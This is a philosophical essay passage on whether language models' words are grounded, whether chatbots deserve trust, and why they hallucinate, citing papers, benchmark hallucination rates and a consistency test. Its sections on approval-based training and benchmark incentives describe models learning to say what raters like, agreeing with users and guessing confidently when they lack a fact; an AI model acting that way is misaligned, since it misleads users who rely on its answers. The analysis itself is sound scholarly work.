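Even text alone contains hints about what expressions stand for. Programmers test their code with lines such as `assert x == 3`, which halts the program unless x equals 3. They usually expect these tests to pass, so a model that often reads `x = 3` followed by this line has some evidence of what `x = 3` does. Bender and Koller accepted that a suitably equipped learner might learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but counted the tests as a partial form of grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring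 Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn about meaning from such tests.

The imaginary learner can query an oracle, ℵ(e, e′ | κ), which returns 1 if the expressions e and e′ have the same value in context κ and 0 otherwise. After finitely many queries, the learner must settle on a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot query the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

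For some languages this is easy. In simple arithmetic, 2 + 6 has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner can go through all strings in a fixed order, stop at the first one the oracle marks as equal to 2 + 6, and use that string's position to represent 2 + 6. It will stop at the same string for 4 + 4, so both expressions get the same number.

This method fails once an expression can change its value from one context to another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden number, M. The programs print whether a number n is less than M. In one of the languages M is infinite, so the answer is always "true". Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". M may be infinite, or it may be 1,001. The learner has to choose the same representation in both cases, but the right answers for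 n = 1,001 differ. The same problem arises at a larger number if the learner asks about larger values, so no finite set of questions is enough.

The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be right about every n, however large. If n cannot exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which M might lie. If n has no limit, a human programmer who had only the oracle's answers could do no better than the learner. Merrill and colleagues said they had proved nothing about natural languages, though they expected a similar result to hold for them.

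Later work took up natural language. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) showed that one could work out which sentences follow from which using a perfect model's probabilities, given certain assumptions about speakers, such as that they avoid redundancy. Someone who has just said that her cat is black will rarely add that she has a cat. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied a similar test to real models and detected such relations well above chance. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted, and they concluded that the theory had not properly allowed for how much people repeat themselves.

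These results all concern relations between expressions. A learner could know every such relation and still be in the same position as Harnad's dictionary reader, unless something connects the expressions to things.

### Reference by way of other people

In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model is connected to the world through people. They hold that a model's internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing through some causal chain and a process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

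Text satisfies the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects us to people who have handled it. A model trained on what those people wrote is connected to uranium in the same way.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and an algorithm then makes the preferred answers more likely. Whether an answer is rewarded now depends on facts about the world. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information about where uranium occurs, carrying that information becomes its function, and the state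 misrepresents the world when it gets the location wrong.

They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes have the same effect. People can word any fact in countless ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the facts than by memorising sentences. This is also a reply to the objection that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many answers. The clearest evidence comes from inside small models trained on records of board games.

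On this view, whether a model's states refer depends on its history, and having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. An untrained model whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model exactly would give the same answers, but none of its states would refer to anything, because no training had selected them. Someone choosing between the two as an adviser, and knowing that they were identical, would have no reason to prefer the one whose states refer.

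The argument's weak point is its reliance on judges. Real judges reward answers that seem accurate, and they may also reward confidence and agreement. If they can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one, training favours states that track plausibility. This is the same difficulty as with the frog, the fly and the bee, since a state's function might be to track the facts or to track what judges approve of. Which of these it is may vary by subject. The case for tracking the facts is strongest where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a model's code has to pass a test.

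Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relation that matters, but objects that an account based on selection history gives us only another concept about grounding, not grounding itself. The same objection would apply equally to every theory of how human words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training connects a model's states to the world, and their theory only has to describe that connection correctly.

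Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the view that a language model's words can refer to things. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) reports that they appeal to the history of the words rather than to anything inside the model. "Uranium" refers to uranium because of how people have used the word since Martin Klaproth named the element in 1789, and anyone who picks up the word from them can use it to refer to the same element. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. They see no special puzzle about how his words refer, since on their view reference doesn't depend on his own contact with things.

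A model also gets its words from us, unlike ants that trace "uranium" in the sand by chance. But Izzy presumably intends to use words as the people who write to him do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Other philosophers disagree, including N. O. Attah, whom Reynolds cites as rejecting both premises of the argument from communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also concede that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that mean nothing, which is more relevant to trust than their argument about meaning.

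### Circumventing the problem, or cheating

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways of getting from a question to statements about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives a set of supported propositions, P(human), or ask a model and interpret its output, which gives a set P(AI). The model is sound on that question if P(AI) ⊆ P(human), that is, if the reliable texts support everything in its answer. Anything they don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

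People can also experience the world directly, but the model cannot. It uses sentences whose writers had already connected the words to things. Floridi and colleagues therefore say that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital of France. Even if some of the model's states do track features of the world, they regard this tracking as parasitic on the connections those writers made.

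Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that most people's knowledge of uranium also depends on other people. They asked whether a model's states have meaning independently of anyone who interprets them, and a state could have such meaning even if the meaning came from us. But unlike people, a text-trained model depends on others for all of its concepts. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledged that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

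Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, thought "circumvent" was too kind a word for what the models do. In a reply written the same month, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he called it cheating. In his view, people ground their first words by trial and error. A child learning to tell nettles from mint, for example, touches both and finds out which one stings. Perhaps a thousand words learned this way are enough to define all the others. A model has not learned even one word this way, so Harnad denies that it can learn from definitions as people do.

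Harnad thinks that language models have no grounding at all, but that people can still learn from them. A definition helps if its words are already grounded for the learner, even if they aren't grounded for the source. If you know what leaves and pots are, you can learn what an aspidistra is from a dictionary, and on Harnad's view you can learn it from a language model too.

He doesn't say what makes such a source good. We rely on a dictionary because lexicographers have checked its entries against how people use words and correct the mistakes that readers find. This work makes the entries better, although the dictionary itself does none of it.

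### The same sentence from two sources

Reynolds leaves the dispute about reference open and asks what would follow if models' states did refer to things. A laboratory can produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" by measuring the sample with a calibrated instrument, while a model with no access to the sample can produce it because figures like this are common in laboratory reports. The two sentences have the same content and are true in the same circumstances.

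Now suppose the sample really contains 5 mg. A working laboratory instrument would have given a different reading, and if the instrument has drifted, a technician can discover this by measuring a standard whose lead content is known. But nothing about the sample can change what the model writes. Reynolds says the laboratory's sentence is strongly answerable to the facts and the model's only weakly.

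Corrective control, the present ability to detect and repair a new error, requires more than answerability. Reynolds attributes it to an "arrangement", a model together with the tools, records and people actually connected to it for a given task. The laboratory example illustrates his five conditions. The lead in the sample must affect the instrument. Someone or something must be able to notice a wrong reading. The check must not repeat the instrument's error, as it might if the laboratory had prepared both with the same contaminated solution. The discrepancy must be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the laboratory must be able to correct its report in time. All five conditions must hold along one connected path. If a monitor signals that a thermometer has drifted and everyone ignores the signal, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but cannot correct the error.

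A model trained only on text can still benefit from correction, because people have corrected textbooks, tables and encyclopaedias for generations. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It helps when someone asks for the melting point of lead, but not when they ask about today's sample. Training against a proof checker or a set of software tests adds further corrections, and while that training lasts, the whole arrangement may have corrective control. If developers then release the model without the checker or tests, it keeps only the benefit of past corrections.

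Some of the corrections a model inherits from its training text do not bring that text closer to the truth. Propagandists, for example, revise their texts according to what persuades people. Training on human approval has a similar weakness, since a model may learn very accurately what its raters like to hear.

On this analysis, the octopus and Izzy have the same limitation, because each depends on what comes down the wire, although their inventors reach opposite conclusions about whether their words refer. Even if the octopus's word "bear" does refer to bears, A is no safer. She needs advice that suits this bear and these sticks, and the octopus can learn about them only if she types a description. If she reports that the first stick has snapped, he can correct his advice as long as he can work out from past conversations what people recommend next, whether or not his words refer to anything.

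Many current systems can search the web, run code or take in images, which gives facts new ways to affect their answers. Reynolds expects each tool to help only with certain questions. Searching medical records should help with questions whose answers are in the records, but not with a question that requires a new blood test, for which the system needs a measuring instrument. He describes an experiment that would compare the two kinds of question, but he has not tested the prediction on real systems. He also concedes that a simpler theory, on which each tool merely supplies relevant information, predicts the same pattern.

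Corrective control should not be a condition of all trustworthiness. A printed table of logarithms cannot correct itself, but once generations of users have found the misprints, we rely on it with good reason, and it deserves the object trust we place in it. Inherited corrections are enough here because logarithms don't change. But to find out how much lead a new sample contains, we need either a live connection to the facts or someone who will check.

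### Obligations and content from the same history

Trustworthiness might still require grounding for another reason. On Simion and Kelp's account, a machine can have obligations because things of its kind have survived by doing something useful. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state can have content because selection preserved it for carrying useful information. Perhaps the history that gives a machine obligations also gives its states meaning. If so, any machine that is trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account would be at least partly grounded.

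An artefact can be trustworthy without having grounded meaning. A good knife is trustworthy at cutting, but nothing in it represents anything. To have content, a system must have the function of carrying information and must also use that information itself. A wall thermometer has this function, because people keep making thermometers for the information they carry about the temperature. But only we use the reading, so the thermometer can fulfil its obligation perfectly without having grounded meaning.

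The inference works better for a trained program whose job is to inform people. If the cancer-detection program dependably recognises common tumours, as it ought to, some of its internal states must respond to tumours and influence its verdicts. Training presumably preserved those states because they did this, so they would meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. If both theories are right, a program that is trustworthy in this respect will normally have states that are about tumours.

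On Simion and Kelp's account, a system can be trustworthy even if none of its states has content. Suppose a hospital installs an untrained cancer program whose random weights happen to match those of a trained one. Its designers mean it to find tumours, so it has a design function and therefore an obligation. It is as strongly disposed to fulfil that obligation as the trained program, so it is just as trustworthy, yet none of its states has content. Nobody will ever come across such a program, but it helps show that although training usually produces both content and dependable performance, only the performance makes a program trustworthy on this account.

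Grounded states don't guarantee trustworthiness either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have grounded states, because a state whose function is to track a fact can fail to track it. Training may also preserve states in a video recommender because they track what keeps people watching. Those states are about something real, but this gives viewers no reason to trust the recommendations.

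Grounded meaning of this kind may also be very common. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked what distinguishes a language model from an industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. If a device that keeps a boiler at a steady temperature has grounded meaning, then grounded meaning is a very low standard to set for a chatbot.

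People who make understanding a condition of trust usually want more than that. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, know what they mean or have any conception of truth. On their view, a chatbot could have states that refer to lead and write that the sample contains 3.2 mg of it without believing that the sample contains any.

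## A chatbot answers a factual question: truthfulness without belief

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One chatbot placed the dissertation at Harvard and another at MIT, though he wrote it at Carnegie Mellon.

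Researchers call a chatbot's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A person who gave three different birthdays for the same man would be lying, joking or bluffing, all of which require some idea of what she knows. A chatbot may have no beliefs at all, but it can still be accurate.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) accepts that chatbots are usually accurate but argues that we should not trust them. His argument against giving them interpersonal trust concerns belief, and his argument against giving them object trust concerns how easily they go wrong.

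### The argument from belief

Pritchard holds that an informant who deserves interpersonal trust must, at a minimum, tell you what she believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if what she says happens to be true. Meeting the condition is not enough to make someone trustworthy, since a car salesman can say only what he believes and still let you buy a car whose condition you have badly misjudged.

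According to Pritchard, a chatbot has learned from enormous amounts of text to mimic human thought, but does not understand the language it uses. Since believing or disbelieving a statement requires understanding it, the chatbot can do neither. On this view, it is more like a thermometer than a liar, and anyone who trusts it as they would a person makes a category mistake. Ryan makes the same charge without the premise about meaning.

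That premise is the weak point. Pritchard says there is a general consensus for it, with some dissent, and refers readers to Mitchell and Krakauer's survey, whose title calls the matter a debate. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also presumes that current systems have no mental states, but cites more optimistic philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Pritchard's own reason is that mimicking reasoning is not the same as reasoning. This is true, but a child who learns long division by copying her teacher may end up doing long division. He also points to errors such as a classifier labeling a panda a gibbon. Errors so unlike ours are good evidence that the system works differently from us, but that does not establish his premise.

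DeepSeek's three answers are better evidence, at least about birthdays. Someone who believes that Kalai was born on 3 July does not say 15 June when asked again, so the model seems to have had no belief about the date, whether or not it understood the question. But this reasoning applies to one question at a time. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and an answer that stays the same however the question is asked looks more like a belief. Consistency may still not be enough for belief, since a printed calendar is consistent too.

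Even if Pritchard is right that chatbots believe nothing, we may still be able to learn from them. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist who teaches evolution in school because it is her job. She teaches it well and keeps her own opinion to herself. She doesn't believe what she says about evolution, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils come to know it from her. Lackey uses the case to argue that speakers can pass on knowledge they don't have themselves.

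Pritchard agrees that the teacher's pupils "can and should rely" on what she tells them. But a pupil who gave up the creationism of his upbringing because of her lessons would feel betrayed if he found out that she was a creationist herself, so Pritchard concludes that she did not deserve his interpersonal trust.

Both points can be right, and together they limit the argument from belief. Even if a speaker's lack of belief makes interpersonal trust inappropriate, people may still be able to learn from her. A defender of Pritchard could reply that the teacher, unlike the chatbot, understands evolution. But she presumably understands creationism too, and could teach it just as fluently. Her lessons are true because she sticks to a curriculum that other people have based on evidence. A chatbot would also need something to keep its answers true, and it isn't obvious that this has to be understanding.

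Whether the teacher betrays anyone is also disputable. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, hold that she seems to do nothing dishonest as a teacher, because the lesson is meant to teach what the science supports, not her private opinions. She would be dishonest if she gave the same speech to a friend who asked what she herself thought about evolution. On this view, Pritchard's minimal condition is too strict even for people. Hawley's account of trust would explain the case by the teacher's commitment to teaching accepted science, which she keeps. A chatbot would then be disqualified from interpersonal trust because it has committed itself to nothing, and its lack of beliefs would matter only if commitments require them.

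### Parachutes and lottery tickets

Pritchard's argument about object trust depends on the concept of safety. He calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. You are safe from a fatal fall while watching television in a penthouse, but not while dangling from its balcony, even if you hold on. A source of information has epistemic safety if it could not easily have been wrong.

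Being right most of the time is not enough for safety. Pritchard describes a parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails each time. He thinks nobody should trust it. His other main example is a lottery ticket. If you conclude from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket merely because it was unlikely to win. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know that your ticket has lost.

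Pritchard argues that knowledge requires safety, so nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting an unsafe source. Chatbots are unsafe because, although they are usually right, they sometimes produce a made-up fact or reference, and could easily have done so on an occasion when they did not. They therefore do not deserve even the trust we place in devices.

Pritchard's parachute example establishes less than he wants. A failure rate of one in a hundred jumps is terrible for a parachute and is reason enough not to use it. He points out that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute. But a reserve also lowers the probability of disaster, to one in 10,000 if each canopy fails once in a hundred jumps and the failures are independent.

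We can separate safety from probability with a parachute that hardly ever fails but easily could. One example would have an electronic lock that jams only if the numbers printed on the pack come up in that day's national lottery. By the standard Pritchard applies to tickets, this parachute could easily fail, since only a few balls would have to fall differently. But the chance of this is one in many millions, and a sensible skydiver would prefer it to the parachute with the flaw, and probably to most parachutes on sale. When we want an object to bring about an outcome, we seem to ask only for a low enough probability of failure, as aviation regulators do with an airliner.

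The lottery ticket is more convincing because it concerns knowledge. A newspaper may well misprint a result more often than once in many millions, so the odds are a more reliable reason to believe you have lost than the printed result is. Yet only the newspaper's reader knows. Something besides probability matters here, and safety is a good candidate. The torn ticket adds less, because looking up the result takes almost no effort, so your friend was foolish whatever she knew. Because the argument is about knowledge, it applies to people who want to know something on a chatbot's word alone, such as someone who asks it for a birthday and writes the answer in a diary.

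This argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot understands anything. Pritchard attributes the chatbot's errors to its being only a mimic, but the argument relies only on the fact that it makes them. It would apply equally to a thermometer with a loose wire, or to a well-read person who understands everything he says but makes up a date rather than admit he has forgotten it. A proof checker, which understands nothing, is about as safe as a source can be. Pritchard says that if developers solved the problems that make chatbots unsafe, the result would deserve at least object trust. So the argument sets a safety requirement that developers have not met yet.

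A model that is unsafe on Kalai's birthday may be perfectly safe on Einstein's, so it is odd to call all generative AI unsafe. Pritchard has a good reply. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot writes can't tell which kind of question she has asked, because the chatbot answers both in the same confident tone. Her way of forming beliefs is unsafe even when she asks a question the model would never get wrong. He recommends using chatbots without trusting them, by checking what they write so that the resulting belief doesn't rest on the chatbot alone. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026) reaches a similar position by arguing that a model can count as a credible expert in the right conditions, but that none of the main theories of testimony justifies believing it merely because it said so.

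However, Pritchard's reply depends on the chatbot's confident tone. If the chatbot gave a date for Einstein but said "I don't know" about Kalai, even a user who never checked its answers would be much safer. Whether a model deserves object trust therefore depends partly on how often it declines to answer when it lacks the fact.

### The charge of bullshit

Some philosophers think that chatbots cannot be expected to make this distinction because truth means nothing to them. They draw on Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which says that a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A bullshitter wants to impress people or get out of an awkward situation, and doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something. They call all of its output bullshit,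 including the true parts, because the model is indifferent to whether any of it is true. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, whereas hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what one is doing.

Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, argues that calling a chatbot a bullshitter is, strictly speaking, a mistake. Truth ranks low among a bullshitter's motives, but a chatbot has no motives at all, so it "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". A bullshitter might also reform and start to care about the truth, which Pritchard thinks a chatbot could never do. He still finds the comparison useful because both could easily say something false, and he argues that this is because neither cares about the truth.

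Hicks and his colleagues could accept most of this, since soft bullshit requires no particular motive. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "indifferent" implies. Pritchard himself adopts Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" for what hallucinations reveal in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, but has reservations about it in *AI and Bullshit*.

His explanation of the errors is the more serious problem. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but a good one could not easily be wrong. A bullshitter could easily be wrong because something other than the truth, such as the wish to impress, determines what he says. If a chatbot has no wishes, we need another explanation for its errors.

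Pritchard also emphasizes how readily a chatbot withdraws a false statement when the user objects, which he takes to show that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. But someone who only half remembered a birthday would back down just as readily, and so might a model that had learned to agree with people. We would need to know whether the chatbot also withdraws true statements when the user objects.

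### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain the guessing by the way developers train and test models, without attributing any attitude to the model. Suppose that we use a pretrained model as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. We then test it on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half plausible errors picked at random. The paper proves that

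err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the proportion of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the proportion of the mixture that it misjudges. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at the chosen threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model that misjudges 10 per cent of a mixture of true and false birthdays will produce errors nearly 20 per cent of the time.

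Birthdays are hard to get right because no one can work them out from other facts about a person. For arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's expected hallucination rate is at least roughly the proportion that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many don't appear at all.

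Kalai and colleagues point out that a finished product need not hallucinate. A database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so. Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to decline to answer. But they have a reason not to, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

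Suppose a model has an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right. Under ordinary marking, a guess scores 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so the model does better to guess. This would be true even at 1 per cent. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to decline. In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) points, answering scores higher on average than declining only when the probability of being right is greater than t.

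| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for a guess at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. They doubt that a few separate hallucination tests would change much while the tests that decide a model's ranking still reward guessing.

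If developers choose between versions of a model by their scores, they will pick the ones that guess, even if the model doesn't want points. That fills the gap in Pritchard's explanation by identifying something other than truth that shapes the answers. It also suggests that a model already has part of what it needs to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well.

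The argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better on average than admitting that it does not know.

### What the guessing rates measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the proportion of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rates for four leading models were as follows.

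| Model | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | not stated | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the figure for Astra with *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and had published the other three in late October.

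A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of Astra's answers are false. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten has a rate of 50 per cent and has made five false statements. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10 per cent but has made six false statements. The difference matters for Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because these count as correct answers, and it can't be used to count the questions that a cautious model declined but would have got right.

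The rate does measure something close to what Pritchard's unquestioning user needs to know, which is what happens when she asks for a fact the model doesn't have. With Astra, she would get a false answer more often than not. With Argon, she would nearly always find out that the model couldn't help, at least on questions like those in the test.

All four are large models that companies trained on huge amounts of human text, yet their hallucination rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen. We would expect the rates to be fairly similar if this kind of training made models indifferent to truth and that indifference caused hallucination. Someone who calls chatbots indifferent to truth may mean that they answer whether or not they have the fact. That is largely true of Astra and mostly false of Argon. Or she may mean that they have no motives at all. That may be true of all four, but it can't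 explain why one of them guesses so much more than another, and it gives a user no reason to avoid Argon.

None of this shows that Argon cares about the truth. Its developers may simply have trained it to decline more often. But this is enough for the user's purposes, just as the creationist's pupils only need her to keep to the curriculum.

Hallucination rates also change quickly. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent tests had found a significant reduction in hallucinations in Astra's predecessor. The incentives may be changing too. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its overall index in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of a model's score and not hallucinating counts for 5 per cent. Five per cent is a small share, but Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of credit in the rankings that developers compete over.

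### Asking the same question again

A model may also get something wrong that it is able to get right. Pritchard's notion of safety concerns what would have happened in situations very similar to the actual one, and testers can approximate these situations by repeating a question or changing it slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google released in November, did both. Its 544 tasks are easy for people and come in families of four closely related versions. One task shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

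The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions, the five models' average fell to 85.8 per cent. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

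Simple arithmetic explains some of this fall. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). This part of the fall doesn't require a hidden flaw like the one in Pritchard's parachute. When people consult a source many times a day, even a small chance of error on each occasion means that it could easily be wrong, so reliability and safety are nearly the same here.

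The test probably makes the models look less dependable than they are on easy questions in general, because it includes only tasks that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results are more worrying for someone who wants a chatbot to read a dial in a photograph than for someone who asks for the date of an event.

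*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4 per cent. It also had the highest guessing rate of the four models. It is unusually consistent on tasks within its abilities but, at maximum effort, unusually likely to answer when it lacks the fact. A single trustworthiness score would hide one of these traits.

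### When we can ask for honesty

We can ask a system to be accurate, and to decline to answer when it lacks a fact, without deciding whether it believes anything, but honesty is harder to ask for. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a definition by Owain Evans and others (2021), under which an AI system is truthful if what it states is true and honest if it believes what it states. Evans and his co-authors preferred to demand truthfulness because they feared that a system required only to be honest might acquire whatever beliefs were convenient to express, or state falsehoods it should have recognised.

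Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think both worries come from too narrow an idea of honesty. They borrow the example of Mary, whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true and she believes it, but she went out with him the night before. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means saying only what one believes and has evidence for, and also being as informative, relevant and clear as the purpose of the conversation requires.

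Truthfulness also means considering what the listener has at stake. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. If Bob wants to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she can honestly tell him that it won't. But if he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should not say so without qualification, because she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that he wouldn't want to rely on her belief if he knew what evidence she had.

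Kalai and colleagues' penalties encourage the same behaviour in a model. A confidence threshold of 50 per cent might be enough for the umbrella, while the hike might need 90 per cent or more. A model that kept to the threshold would decline to answer when Norma does, which would protect Bob just as well, even if the model never considered him. So developers can demand and test for much of the behaviour that honesty requires without settling whether the system is honest.

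Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that we can call a system itself honest or dishonest only if we think it appropriate to treat it as a person, because honesty is tied to trust and not to mere reliance. They take no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but they object to arguing that a system is safe partly because it has no agency and partly because it is honest. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue this way for their proposed "Scientist AI". If it really has no agency, it can no more be honest or dishonest than a calculator can, and its designers should speak of its reliability instead. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its model Claude as having a character and hopes it can be like a brilliant friend with a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge. Anthropic can therefore ask Claude to be honest without contradicting itself, even though it may be wrong about what Claude is.

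This does not quite rule out expecting honesty from tools. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the sense that trust requires, but they concede that if Simion and Kelp are right that artefacts have obligations, their account of honesty would apply to artefacts that take part in the right kind of conversation. A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, even if nobody can accuse the chatbot of dishonesty.

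Where honesty does apply, its requirements are often unclear because they depend on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would harm her client is not being dishonest as a lawyer, though she might be if she kept the same facts from a friend who asked. People use the same chatbot as a lawyer, a doctor and a friend, sometimes in a single conversation, and nobody has settled which role it is playing. The role makes no difference when someone asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, because a lawyer, a doctor or a friend who didn't know the date should say so.

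## A diagnosis traced inside a language model: whether trust needs understanding

A doctor may have nowhere to look up what is wrong with a patient, so if she asks a language model, she wants it to work something out from the symptoms. The model could instead repeat a phrase that often follows such symptoms in medical writing, and the answer might look the same. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic distinguished these two processes in one simple case.

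In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. She was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model which other symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, which the description had not mentioned and which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can damage the liver.

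A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one by one reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce much of the first one's computation using 30 million replacement units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, which they call features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a place or a disease. They labelled each feature by reading the passages that activate it. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active for one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each one affects later features and the answer. Finally, they removed the weak arrows and grouped features with similar meanings.

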